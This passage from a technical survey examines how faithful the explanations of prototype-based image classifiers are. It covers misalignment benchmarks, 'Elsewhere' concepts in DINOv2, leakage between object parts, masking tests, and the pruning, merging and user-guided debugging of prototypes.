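Xu-Darme and colleagues compared these methods with enlargement in a deletion test. They removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how far the similarity score fell. If the highlighted pixels produced the score, removing them should lower it sharply. They removed at most 2% of the photograph, about the area of one ProtoPNet grid cell, because a network may react unpredictably to large holes. Both SmoothGrads and relevance propagation identified the important pixels better than enlargement did. This comparison was one reason Schlinge and colleagues chose relevance propagation for their heatmaps.

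Carmichael and colleagues are more skeptical, arguing that nobody can verify how a method divides a score among the pixels of a receptive field. Their network, PixPNet, instead restricts the receptive field so that each cell can depend only on a limited patch. An algorithm works out exactly which pixels are in that patch, and the heatmap marks them. This guarantees that the evidence lies inside the marked area, but not that every pixel in it matters.

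### Changing only the pixels outside the box

A network with a large receptive field offers no such guarantee, but it is possible to measure how far its boxes can mislead. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) propose a test in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. If the box contains all the evidence, then changing the pixels outside it should not affect the prototype's score. The test has four steps:

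1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity in the photograph.
2. Draw the smallest rectangle around the top 10% of its enlarged activation map.
3. Adjust the pixels outside this box in 40 small steps, each of which changes them in the direction that lowers the prototype's similarity the most.
4. Compute the activation map again and compare it with the original.

The comparison yields several measures. The activation change is the share of the prototype's similarity lost after the adjustment. The location change is 1 minus the IoU of the boxes before and after the adjustment. The rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that have a higher similarity than this one.

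Sacha and colleagues tested four networks on CUB, all with the same ResNet-34 backbone, and averaged three training runs.

| Network | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |

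The similarity score of ProtoPNet's strongest prototype fell by almost a quarter, although nothing inside its box had changed. With a VGG16 backbone, which has a smaller receptive field, it fell by only 7.0%. This supports the idea that the receptive field is a large part of the problem.

The differences between networks are harder to interpret because the networks measure similarity in different ways. With ProtoPNet's steep formula, a similarity of 3.9 drops by 23.7% if the squared distance rises from 0.02 to about 0.05, so a small shift in the features is enough to cause that drop. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's good result comes from its similarity measure, because its scores hardly changed when they removed the losses that distinguish its training.

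The accuracy column is weak evidence of whether the boxes are right, because a class score depends on many prototypes, most of which match somewhere outside the strongest prototype's box. Changing the pixels where those others match can lower accuracy even if every box is correct.

The test also measures a worst case, so it shows that pixels outside the box can change the score, but not that they contributed much to it in the original photograph. It favors vague heatmaps because a large box leaves fewer pixels to adjust. A low activation change is therefore more convincing when the box is small.

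Sacha and colleagues also found a way to reduce the problem with little extra computation. During training, they covered up to six random rectangles in half of the photographs with gray or noise. ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7% to 5.0%, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.6%. They then added a loss that compares the activation map for the full photograph with the map for a copy showing only the marked region. At its strongest setting, this loss reduced the activation change to 1.7%, but accuracy dropped back to 76.5% and training took about 40% longer. Neither method helped ProtoPool much.

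### "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2

An activation map can be accurate and still lie entirely off the object when the evidence is on the object. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe concepts with such maps in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each patch's feature vector as a sum of a few concept vectors. The network learned 32,000 concept vectors from 1.4 million ImageNet photographs and uses about eight of them for each patch.

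The researchers then ranked the concepts by how much they contributed to each class, multiplying a concept's average activation by the weight a simple classifier gave it. For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three concepts was active across much of the photograph but not on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts and report them in a wide range of ImageNet classes.

Such a concept looks like a detector for grass or snow when judged by its activation map alone. To find out what it depended on, the researchers used RISE, a method that hides random portions of a photograph and records the concept's activation each time. A pixel's importance is the average activation over the versions in which that pixel was visible. Each explanation required running the network 8,000 times.

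Suppose a photograph shows a rabbit on grass, and random masks hide the rabbit half the time and, independently, the grass half the time. Two concepts are active on the grass patches. The first is a real grass concept, with an activation of 0.8 when the grass is visible and 0 otherwise. The second is an Elsewhere concept, with an activation of 0.8 when the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise.

| | Grass concept | Elsewhere concept |
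|---|---|---|
| Where the activation map is bright | Grass | Grass |
| Average activation when the rabbit is visible | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average activation when the grass is visible | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The activation maps are the same, but the masking results are reversed. In the DINOv2 examples, the animal was consistently the most important region. Masking the animal made the concept disappear, even though the patches where the concept had been active were still in the photograph.

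Fel and colleagues interpret the concept as "not the object, but the object exists". Masking shows that the concept depends on the animal, but not why the network would learn it. The researchers suggest that it helps because the classifier uses an average over all patches, so evidence about the rabbit counts just as much when it is stored in the grass. This could also make the network more robust when something hides part of the animal.

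Background Overlap would count an Elsewhere concept as a background concept. This matters for the DINOv2 version of ProtoPNet, whose heatmaps fell mostly outside the bird in Zhu and colleagues' examples. Its prototypes may have matched the water and branches, or information about the bird that DINOv2 had stored in those regions. Hiding the bird would help distinguish these two possibilities.

### When an outline concept is useful

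Fel and colleagues repeated the ranking for segmentation, the task of assigning every patch or pixel of a photograph to an object or the background. All of the 50 most important concepts followed contours, marking limbs, silhouettes, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. A segmentation model has to find the boundaries between objects, so outline concepts are relevant to its task.

The vectors of these border concepts were also more similar to each other than those of randomly chosen concepts. A vector comparison might therefore flag some of them as redundant, even though they respond to different kinds of edges.

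A bird classifier has a weaker reason to use outlines, since an outline's shape helps to identify a species but its contrast with the background does not. One way to test whether a concept depends on shape or contrast is to replace the background with a plain light color and then with a plain dark one. This reverses the contrast along much of the outline without changing the shape. A shape concept should keep most of its score in both versions, while a concept that depends on contrast should lose it in one of them. The colors must differ clearly from the plumage, or the outline will disappear.

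### Measuring leakage between parts

A heatmap can cover exactly the right part and still mislead. Suppose a concept for wing color highlights the wing. If the features at the wing also carry information about the head, the network may have predicted the wing color from the head. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) calls this intra-object leakage and tests for it by checking whether the features of one part can predict the attributes of another.

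They first divided each object into regions with PDiscoFormer, the part discovery method. For every region, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict all the attributes from that region's features alone. They measured its performance by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when photographs that have an attribute get higher scores than those that do not. The part specificity of a part g, such as the head, is then

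PS(g) = average mAP of the regions that match g − average mAP of all other regions

where both averages cover only the attributes of g. The overall score is the average over all parts. For example, if the head region predicts head attributes with an mAP of 0.40 and the other regions average 0.38, the part specificity of the head is only 0.02. The wing, belly and tail features are then nearly as good for describing the head as the head features are.

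A low score does not prove leakage. Many birds with a black head also have black wings, so an honest look at the wing reveals something about the head. The researchers therefore computed the features in two ways:

- **Late masking** runs the whole photograph through the backbone and then averages the features inside each region. Information can move between regions before the mask applies. Most part-based methods work like this.
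- **Early masking** applies the mask inside the backbone, at every layer. Each region exchanges information only with its own patches, so nothing can leak in from the rest of the object.

The natural correlations between parts are the same in both versions, so a higher score with early masking suggests leakage in the late-masking version. The table shows results for four transformer backbones on CUB and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing hat".

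| Backbone | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

All seven backbones that allowed both kinds of masking scored higher with early masking. Scores rose 1.2-fold to 3.7-fold on CUB and about 4-fold to 15-fold on CelebA. Scores on CUB stayed low even without leakage, probably because the colors of a bird's parts are strongly related, whereas CelebA attributes such as smiling and wearing a hat are only weakly related. CUB is therefore a poor dataset for measuring leakage, although it is the usual test for part-based explanations.

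DINOv3, the newest backbone, was more affected than the original DINO, scoring lower on CUB with late masking (0.019 against 0.036). Backbones designed to keep information local did not solve the problem. The best of them on CUB, SelfPatch, scored only 0.047 with late masking.

Tomczyk and colleagues tested a transformer version of ProtoPNet and found that it kept most of its evidence after they covered the regions the evidence supposedly came from. Leakage may also explain this result, because covering one part of the bird removes little information if the rest of the bird carries the same information.

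### Processing each part separately

Aniraj and colleagues turned early masking into a method for training part-based models. In the first stage, a transformer processes the whole photograph and divides the object into parts. In the second, another transformer processes each part separately and predicts the attributes. For each attribute, the model gives most weight to the part with the highest score.

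The masks between the stages can be hard or soft. A hard mask assigns each patch to a single part, which prevents leakage but gives the first stage little information about how to improve its boundaries. A soft mask gives each patch a degree of membership in every part, which makes training easier but allows some leakage. The researchers prefer a compromise called a straight-through mask, which uses hard masks to make predictions and soft masks to calculate the training updates.

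They compared the discovered parts with the annotated ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random division.

| Model | Agreement, CUB | Agreement, CelebA | Part specificity, CUB | Part specificity, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 50.3 | 49.5 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 42.0 | 69.4 | 0.046 | 0.167 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 71.0 | 80.3 | 0.052 | 0.163 |
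| Two stages, straight-through masks | 73.9 | 97.5 | 0.056 | 0.167 |

The parts probably improved because the two-stage model cannot use pixels outside the mask, so training favors masks that cover all the useful pixels. With leakage, a mask over a small patch of the wing is enough to predict everything about the wing.

The one-stage model kept its backbone fixed, whereas the two-stage models also trained a second backbone, and this extra training might have helped by itself. The two-stage model with soft masks is a useful control because it had the same extra training. On CUB, it agreed with the annotations less than the one-stage model did, so strict separation seems to be what mattered. On CelebA, it did clearly better than the one-stage model, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

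Aniraj and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, where a model might recognize a disease from a drainage tube instead of the affected tissue. They measured how often the most predictive part overlapped the area radiologists had marked. The rate rose from 58% with one stage to 76% with straight-through masks. But any overlap counts, which favors larger parts, and the straight-through masks were larger. In the examples shown, they covered both lungs, while the one-stage model often marked only the left one. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the size of the parts.

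Separating the parts more than halved the model's speed, from 310 images per second to 143. The two-stage model predicted attributes about as well as the one-stage model on CUB (an mAP of 34.2 against 34.7) but much worse on CelebA (63.5 against 72.0). Adding the predictions of both stages raised the scores to 36.3 and 73.9. But the first stage uses the whole photograph, so the combined prediction again includes evidence that may have leaked between parts. The second stage alone is the better choice for a user who needs to know where the evidence came from.

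The second stage could still receive some information about the rest of the object through the shape of a mask, because the first stage processes the whole photograph before setting the boundaries of each part.

### Wing and tail concepts that depend on the head

Leakage lets a wing concept use the head, and training on the labels can encourage this. Saralajew and colleagues, who had traced many body, wing and tail concepts to the head, also measured how much the labels contributed. Their backbone, BagNet-33, limits each feature to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which rules out leakage between distant regions. For each concept, they checked whether the center of the patch that produced the score lay within about 34 pixels of the annotated part.

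They trained the model twice, once with the usual species-level labels and once with each photograph's original labels. The table shows how often the patch was close to the right part.

| Concepts about the | Same labels for the whole species | Labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

Head concepts were 4.4 times as likely as body concepts to be in the right place with species-level labels, but only 1.3 times as likely with labels for each photograph. The backbone was the same, so the difference comes from the labels. Labeling each photograph did not help much with tails and legs, which are small and often hidden.

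These percentages cover only cases where the concept was present, the relevant part was visible, and the model predicted the concept correctly. They do not show what the model relied on when it was wrong.

In this model, the heatmap accurately shows that a score for tail color comes from the head, so a user who looks at the patch can see that the concept's name is misleading. A backbone with a large receptive field could learn the same shortcut while its heatmap stayed on the tail, and the user could not tell from the heatmap.

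Restricting the patch size also lowers concept accuracy, from 95.8% with a standard ResNet-50 to 90.4% with BagNet-33 and 76.2% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Part of the ResNet's advantage is suspect, though. A simple classifier could identify the species from the ResNet's concept scores 72% of the time, compared with 43% for BagNet-33. The best classifier trained on the human annotations for each photograph reached only 37.5%. The ResNet's concept scores therefore seem to contain a lot of information about the species beyond the concepts themselves.

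Saralajew and colleagues also ran a masking test that works for any backbone. They blurred the annotated part for each concept and measured how much the concept's score fell. As controls, they blurred an unrelated part or a random area. They compared the local model with a concept embedding model, which passes the classifier a whole vector for each concept in addition to its score. Both models used species-level labels.

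| Model | Drop after blurring the right part | An unrelated part | A random area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model (scores from −1 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 |
| Concept embedding model (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

Blurring the right part lowered the local model's score by 0.437 on average, but by 0.755 for head concepts and only 0.135 for the others. We would expect this difference if many of the other concepts also depended on the head. Without the controls, the average drop would have looked like good evidence that the concepts were in the right place.

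The concept embedding model's concept scores barely changed with any of the blurring, yet blurring the correct part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The model's decisions depended on the blurred parts, but a user could not have told this from the scores.

### How to run and read a masking test

A masking test needs a foreground mask, a way to hide pixels and a control. Each way of hiding pixels has side effects. Blurring removes fine texture but can leave the color, so a concept for "black wing" might still respond. Filling the whole bird with a plain color removes both texture and color but leaves a bird-shaped patch, which an outline concept may still respond to. Expanding the mask and filling it with a plausible background avoids the silhouette. If two or more of these methods agree, the result is less likely to be a side effect of one of them.

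The control should hide an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image. To test the wing, a program could hide an equally large area of the belly and another in the background. The result for the wing means little unless hiding it lowers the score clearly more than hiding these control areas does.

It also helps to record two similarities after masking. The similarity at the grid cell where the prototype originally matched shows whether that match depended on the hidden pixels. The highest similarity anywhere in the photograph is the one that enters the class score. If a mask covers the left wing, the prototype may match the right wing instead. The similarity at the original cell would then drop sharply and the maximum would barely change, even though the prototype is a good wing prototype.

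No single mask is enough for a diagnosis. Hiding the whole bird can show that a wing prototype depends on the bird, but not whether it depends on the wing or the head. Hiding only the wing can leave the score unchanged even if the wing contributed, because the same information may have leaked elsewhere. The table lists what each result implies.

| Hidden area | Score falls clearly more than with the controls | Score hardly changes |
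|---|---|---|
| The whole object | The concept depends on the object. If its heatmap lies off the object, it may be an Elsewhere concept. | The concept probably depends on the background, unless the silhouette left by the mask is enough for it. |
| The background | The concept depends at least partly on the surroundings or on the contrast along the outline. | The concept does not need the background, even if its heatmap is bright there. |
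| The marked region | The region carries evidence, but other regions may carry some too. | The evidence comes from somewhere else, or other regions carry the same information. |

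## Removing or merging concepts in a trained model

Once a test has identified a redundant or off-target prototype, editing the trained network takes less work than training a new one. ProtoPNet has an automatic rule for deleting background prototypes. Later methods merge similar prototypes or let a person choose which ones to remove. All of these repairs leave the pretrained backbone unchanged, so its features still contain any information they had about the object's surroundings.

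### ProtoPNet's pruning rule

The rule depends on a prototype's nearest neighbors, the training patches whose features are most similar to it. Chen and colleagues found that these patches usually show the same thing and come mostly from the prototype's own species. For example, one prototype's neighbors all showed the heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another's all showed the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. When the neighbors came from a mixture of species, the prototype usually showed background. This makes sense because many species can appear against the same background, such as a blue sky, while few share a feature like a yellow wing stripe.

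With the original settings, which Wang and colleagues also used, the rule finds the six training patches nearest to each prototype and deletes the prototype if fewer than three of them come from its own species. Projection has already set each prototype equal to a training patch of its species, so that patch is always one of the six. The rule therefore keeps the prototype if at least two of the other five also come from its species.

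The rule tests whether a feature is specific to one species. It doesn't use a foreground mask, so it doesn't check whether the feature lies on the bird. Suppose half of the patches that resemble a water prototype come from its own species, because that species is nearly always photographed at sea. If the other five neighbors are a random sample of these patches, the prototype has an 81% chance of being kept. Now suppose ten sparrow species equally share the streaked brown wing that another prototype represents. Only a tenth of the similar patches come from that prototype's own species, so its chance of being kept is 8%, and the rule would usually delete it even though it lies on the bird.

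Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) began their work on merging, in *ProtoPShare*, with prototypes that ProtoPNet's rule had wrongly deleted. They inspected the deleted prototypes and judged that about 30% showed significant parts instead of background. They relied on enlarged activation maps, which can show the wrong location, and they do not report how many people made the judgments. By their estimate, the rule was still right about most of the prototypes it deleted, but they did not estimate how many background prototypes it missed.

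### What pruning does to accuracy

Wang and colleagues deleted 666 of the 2,000 prototypes from a ProtoPNet that had a VGG19 backbone and was trained on cropped CUB photographs. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%, then rose to 78.0% after they relearned the weights of the last layer. The network had therefore been using the deleted prototypes, but the remaining ones could replace them almost completely.

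They also pruned a version trained with their closeness loss, which pulls prototypes of different species towards each other. The rule deleted only 409 prototypes, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that fewer of this model's prototypes were on the background. However, accuracy fell by 5.0 points before they relearned the weights, about twice as much per deleted prototype as in the ordinary ProtoPNet. This may be because more of the deleted prototypes showed useful parts that resembled those of other species.

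Schlinge and colleagues included a pruned ProtoPNet in their comparison of prototype networks. On CUB, the pruning rule deleted far fewer prototypes than in Wang and colleagues' test, leaving about 1,892 of 2,000. The table shows the average accuracy and standard deviation over four runs for all four datasets.

| Dataset | Original accuracy (%) | Pruned accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 70.18 ± 1.32 | 69.12 ± 1.81 | −1.06 |
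| Stanford Cars (car models) | 82.60 ± 1.07 | 81.77 ± 0.55 | −0.83 |
| NICO (animals, with different backgrounds in training and testing) | 90.04 ± 1.30 | 90.19 ± 1.15 | +0.15 |
| AWA2 (attributes of animals) | 43.86 ± 3.01 | 40.61 ± 8.45 | −3.25 |

Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the deleted prototypes, which they presume were on the background, still play a significant role in classification. The table is weak support for this, because the drop on CUB is smaller than one standard deviation and accuracy on NICO did not fall. If the original and pruned results on CUB were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.1 points, as large as the drop.

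Each pruned network presumably came from one of the original four, so the results are probably not independent. In that case, a drop of about one point in every run would be more convincing than it would seem from the standard deviations. The study reports only averages, not the results of each run, so readers cannot check whether every run dropped.

Even a reliable drop would not show that the background was responsible, because some of the deleted prototypes may have marked real parts. The background scores on CUB hardly changed after pruning, so Schlinge and colleagues suspected that the rule had not effectively removed the background prototypes. But deleting 5% of the prototypes could not have changed these scores much. For example, pruning would have lowered an average Background Overlap of 20% only to about 15% if every deleted prototype lay entirely on the background and the deleted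 prototypes appeared in explanations as often as the others.

Wang and colleagues' result is better evidence that a network uses the prototypes this rule deletes, because accuracy dropped more and mostly recovered after the weights were relearned. It also shows why a pruning test should report accuracy both before relearning, to measure how much the network relied on the deleted prototypes, and afterward, to measure whether it needs them.

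Pruning shortens explanations only slightly. In Schlinge and colleagues' CUB networks, it reduced the average number of prototypes per photograph with more than a tenth of the highest similarity from 1,348 to 1,262. The pruning rule also does not check for duplicates. Six copies of a distinctive wing prototype all have neighbors from their own species, so it keeps all six.

### Merging prototypes that respond alike

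ProtoPShare, the method of Rymarczyk and colleagues, replaces similar prototypes with a single shared one. In an ordinary ProtoPNet, for instance, Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow may each have a prototype for the eye. Training pushes the prototypes of different species apart, so two such vectors can be far from each other even when they represent the same thing. ProtoPShare therefore compares how the prototypes respond to the training photographs:

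similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

Here g(x, p) is the highest similarity that prototype p reaches anywhere in photograph x, and the sum covers all training photographs. The following example uses three photographs.

| Photograph | Eye prototype, Henslow's sparrow | Eye prototype, Lincoln's sparrow | A wing prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
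| 3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The squared differences between the two eye prototypes are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0.06, so their similarity is 1/0.06, or about 16.7. The similarity between the first eye prototype and the wing prototype is 1/12.5, or 0.08, so the method would merge the two eye prototypes first.

Starting from a trained ProtoPNet, it repeats four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of prototypes.
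2. Select the most similar pairs, enough to merge a fixed share of the prototypes, such as 5%.
3. Delete one prototype of each pair and add its weights to those of the other, which then serves both species.
4. Relearn the weights of the last layer for 25 iterations.

The formula uses only the largest value in each photograph, so the method doesn't check whether two prototypes match the same place. If a head prototype and a wing prototype both score high on one species and low on all others, the method may merge them, and the explanation would lose one of the two parts. Also comparing the locations of the largest values would prevent this.

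In a user study, 57 people each answered five questions. Each question showed two pairs of prototypes, one that was most similar by ProtoPShare's measure and one that was closest in vector distance. People had to choose the pair with the more consistent meaning. They chose ProtoPShare's pair in 195 of 285 answers and the other pair in 61, and could not decide in 29. This supports the measure for the most similar pairs, but the study did not test the less similar pairs that ProtoPShare merges later.

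### The cost of merging

Rymarczyk and colleagues cut networks from 2,000 prototypes to between 400 and 1,000. The table compares the reduced networks with ProtoPNets that had the same number of prototypes from the start, and with the full networks Chen and colleagues trained earlier. All numbers are accuracies on cropped CUB photographs.

| Backbone | Prototypes left | After merging | ProtoPNet trained with that number | ProtoPNet with 2,000 |
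|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 73.6% | 71.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 74.7% | 46.2% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 600 | 76.5% | 70.8% | 80.1% |

Merging seems to lower the score by about four to five points, but the last column comes from separate training runs, so the true drop could be somewhat different. Training many prototypes and then merging them worked better than training only a few, by about two points on the ResNets and more on the DenseNets. The 46.2% result is so far below the others that its training run may have failed.

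Accuracy also depends on how the prototypes are merged. Merging 5% of them at a time preserved more accuracy than merging 10% or 15%. Relearning only the last layer worked best. When the prototypes or the whole network were also retrained, the ResNet-34 version reached at most 65.9%. Each network had a point after which accuracy fell steeply, so the researchers recommend checking accuracy on a validation set after every step.

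Like Chen and colleagues, they prove a limit on how much the scores can change. However, their proof assumes that merged prototypes have nearby vectors, so it does not cover prototypes with distant vectors. The method's main advantage is that it can merge those too.

Accuracy is also a poor test of whether the merged prototypes represented the same concept. As a control, Rymarczyk and colleagues merged prototypes at random, and accuracy stayed surprisingly high even after they had removed half of the prototypes. A network can apparently adjust its weights to compensate for many bad merges. Anyone using the method should therefore check the merged groups as well as the accuracy.

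### Merged copies still count several times

ProtoPShare often merges prototypes from different species. In one example, it combined eighteen prototypes from seventeen species into a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings. Such merges make the network smaller, but they don't reduce repetition within a species. This fits Lin and Wright's results, in which ProtoPShare's Diversity score was only slightly higher than ProtoPNet's.

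Merging copies within a species shortens the explanation but does not immediately change the score. For the earlier example of a bird with six prototypes on the same spot of the wing, the table shows what happens to the score if the method merges the six copies or if someone deletes five of them.

| | Matches shown | Wing points | Other points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 10 | 6 × 2.0 = 12 | 6 | 18 |
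| After merging the copies | 5 | 1 × 2.0 × weight 6 = 12 | 6 | 18 |
| After deleting five copies | 5 | 1 × 2.0 = 2 | 6 | 8 |

After merging, the wing still accounts for two thirds of the score. But as long as the display includes the weights, the reader sees one match with a weight of 6 instead of six matches that falsely appear to corroborate each other.

Deletion removes the extra points, but the competing species from the same example, with 17 points from ten parts, would then win by a wide margin, mainly because it has twice as many prototypes. Per region, the two species are close, at 1.6 and 1.7 points. The network has to relearn its weights after such a deletion and may again give the remaining wing prototype a large weight, which is reasonable if the wing really is the best evidence.

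### Asking people which prototypes to forget

Neither pruning nor merging uses any knowledge of what a prototype shows. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, which gets this knowledge from a person. It shows the user each prototype on the training photographs that activate it most, five per prototype for birds. The user can mark an activation as a confound, something that occurs with the class in the training data but isn't part of the object, or mark a prototype as worth keeping.

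For each confound, the program cuts out the area that contains 95% of the activation and adds its features to a list of forbidden concepts. The user decides whether the ban applies to one class or all classes. The program also keeps a second list of valid concepts. It then trains the network further and shows the user the new prototypes, repeating these steps until the user finds no more confounds.

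The additional training uses ProtoPNet's usual losses and two new ones:

forgetting loss = average over classes of the highest similarity between any prototype of the class and any forbidden concept

remembering loss = −(average over classes of the lowest similarity between any prototype of the class and any valid concept)

Suppose a class has two prototypes, whose similarities to a forbidden patch of water are 4.0 and 0.3. The forgetting loss for this class is the larger of the two, 4.0, and training lowers it by moving the first prototype away from the water. The patch stays on the list of forbidden patches, so the loss will rise again if either prototype moves toward it in a later round.

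The remembering loss can encourage redundant prototypes. It depends on the lowest similarity between any prototype and any valid concept, so it is lowest when every prototype resembles every valid concept. If a user approves a head and a wing, the loss pulls both prototypes towards both parts instead of letting each specialize. This probably had little effect on the published results, because Bontempelli and colleagues switched the loss off for birds and used it only in the last round for X-rays. Matching each valid concept with one prototype would avoid the problem.

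### Results on confounded data

In the first experiment, the researchers added colored squares to the training photographs of three out of five bird species, using a different color for each species. The test photographs had no squares, so a network that relied on them did badly. After a user marked one example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched a ProtoPNet trained without squares. An earlier method, IAIA-BL, which penalizes activation on pixels that people have marked as irrelevant, did not reach this level even with masks for every training photograph. However, the squares are an easy case because they look the same wherever they appear. ProtoPDebug still sometimes learned a prototype for water, which was not on the forbidden list.

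The second experiment used natural backgrounds. The researchers pasted test birds onto the backgrounds of other species to find which species' backgrounds misled the network. They compared networks trained with and without backgrounds, chose the 20 species with the largest difference, and corrected the worst five. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. It also shows the average share of the two prototypes' strongest activation that lay on the bird.

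| Species | F1 before | F1 after | On the bird before | On the bird after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 75% | 83% |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 61% | 92% |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 60% | 90% |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 79% | 94% |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 86% | 84% |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.62 | 72% | 88% |

The prototypes clearly moved towards the birds, but classification improved less. More than half of the total gain in F1 came from the green violetear. The flycatcher's activation improved about as much as the violetear's, yet its F1 score rose by only 0.02. The five species had the most misleading backgrounds, so the gains would probably be smaller for a typical species.

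Correcting one confound sometimes led to another. For one species, the network first learned tree branches, and after the user forbade those, it learned a chain. The user accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of corrections. In each round, a user has to look at 50 heatmaps for five species with two prototypes each, and would have to look at 10,000 for a full ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes. Merging prototypes first could reduce this number considerably.

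The third experiment tested ProtoPDebug on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images came from different collections, so a model could predict the label from marks on the images or areas outside the body. ProtoPDebug raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54 on X-rays from two other collections. The higher score is still poor. About a third of the test images were positive, so labeling every image positive would give an F1 score of 0.51 for the positive class. If 0.54 is instead an average over both classes, random guessing would reach about 0.49. The researchers corrected only obvious confounds, such as arms and elbows, and suggest that a medical expert could give more detailed feedback.

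All of these experiments used fixed pretrained layers and omitted projection, because projecting the prototypes tended to move them closer to the confounds. Without projection, a prototype no longer equals the features of an actual training patch, so the picture shown to the user is only a nearby example. This weakens the claim that "this looks like that".

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split a prototype that mixes several concepts, in addition to choosing which prototypes to forget or keep. Splitting would be useful for a prototype that marks the head in some photographs and the belly in others.

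### Should a background concept go?

These methods treat background prototypes as errors, but the background can be real evidence. Suppose two equally common species look alike, but one appears over water in 90% of photographs and the other in 10%. A network that uses only the presence of water to tell them apart will identify 90% of the birds correctly, and a bird watcher would use the same clue.

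One reason to delete the water prototype is that this relationship may not hold elsewhere. If a new collection shows both species over water half the time, the network will be right only 50% of the time. The water could also outweigh good evidence from the plumage. In the COVID-19 example, the relationship came from how researchers had assembled the data, so there was no reason to expect it in another hospital.

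Bontempelli and colleagues accept that context can be valid for some classes. They point out that snow may help a network recognize winter but should not help it tell a dog from a wolf. Their method can forbid snow for the animals while allowing it for winter. Context that is informative but not completely reliable, such as water for a seabird, is harder to handle. Lin and Wright found that their model was more accurate when training tolerated some background, which suggests that a total ban can remove useful evidence. Whether to keep that evidence depends on where people will use the classifier, which cannot be decided from accuracy on test photographs from the same collection.

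Hiding a prototype from the display while it still counts towards the score makes the explanation misleading. If the bird's parts contribute 15 points and the water 3, a reader who sees only the 15 cannot understand why the species beat another that scored 16. Showing the water as a separate item labeled "surroundings" would be better, because the reader could then see how much the decision depends on it and judge whether it is relevant.

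Deleting the prototype from the network as well makes the displayed sum correct, but the background can still influence it. A wing prototype may respond partly to the water around the bird because of the large receptive fields that Carmichael and colleagues describe. When the network relearns its weights after the deletion, it can give such a prototype more weight. The explanation then shows only bird parts although the water still affects the decision, which makes it more misleading than one that includes a water prototype. The recovery to 78.0% in Wang and colleagues' pruning test could have come from better use of the bird's parts, from background information in the remaining prototypes, or from both.

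Bontempelli and colleagues' method of pasting birds onto other backgrounds could help show whether deleting a prototype makes the network depend less on the background. A researcher could measure how much the class scores change when the background changes, before and after deleting the prototype. If they change just as much afterwards, the network still depends on the background and only the explanation has changed. When the bird removed from a background was larger than the one pasted in, Bontempelli and colleagues filled the gap with random pixels, which could also affect the scores. Pasting each bird back onto its own background with similar gaps would control for this.

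## Training concepts to differ from one another

Editing a trained network can remove repeated concepts, but training can also discourage them from forming. This requires a rule that ProtoPNet's losses do not include. The rule can apply to the concept vectors, the choice of concepts for each class, the image patches or the heatmaps. Making concepts differ in one of these respects does not always make them differ in the others. For example, two concepts' heatmaps can peak in the same cell even when their vectors are at right angles.

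The rules also differ in strength. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss, so concepts can still repeat if this lowers the classification loss by more than the penalty, while a hard constraint makes certain solutions impossible.

### TesNet's orthogonality penalty

TesNet uses a soft constraint on the vectors. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, kept ProtoPNet's ten concept vectors per class but set the length of each to 1. (They are not the team that proposed support prototypes.) They then added a penalty for vectors of the same class that are not at right angles:

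orthogonality loss = sum over classes of ‖B·Bᵀ − I‖²

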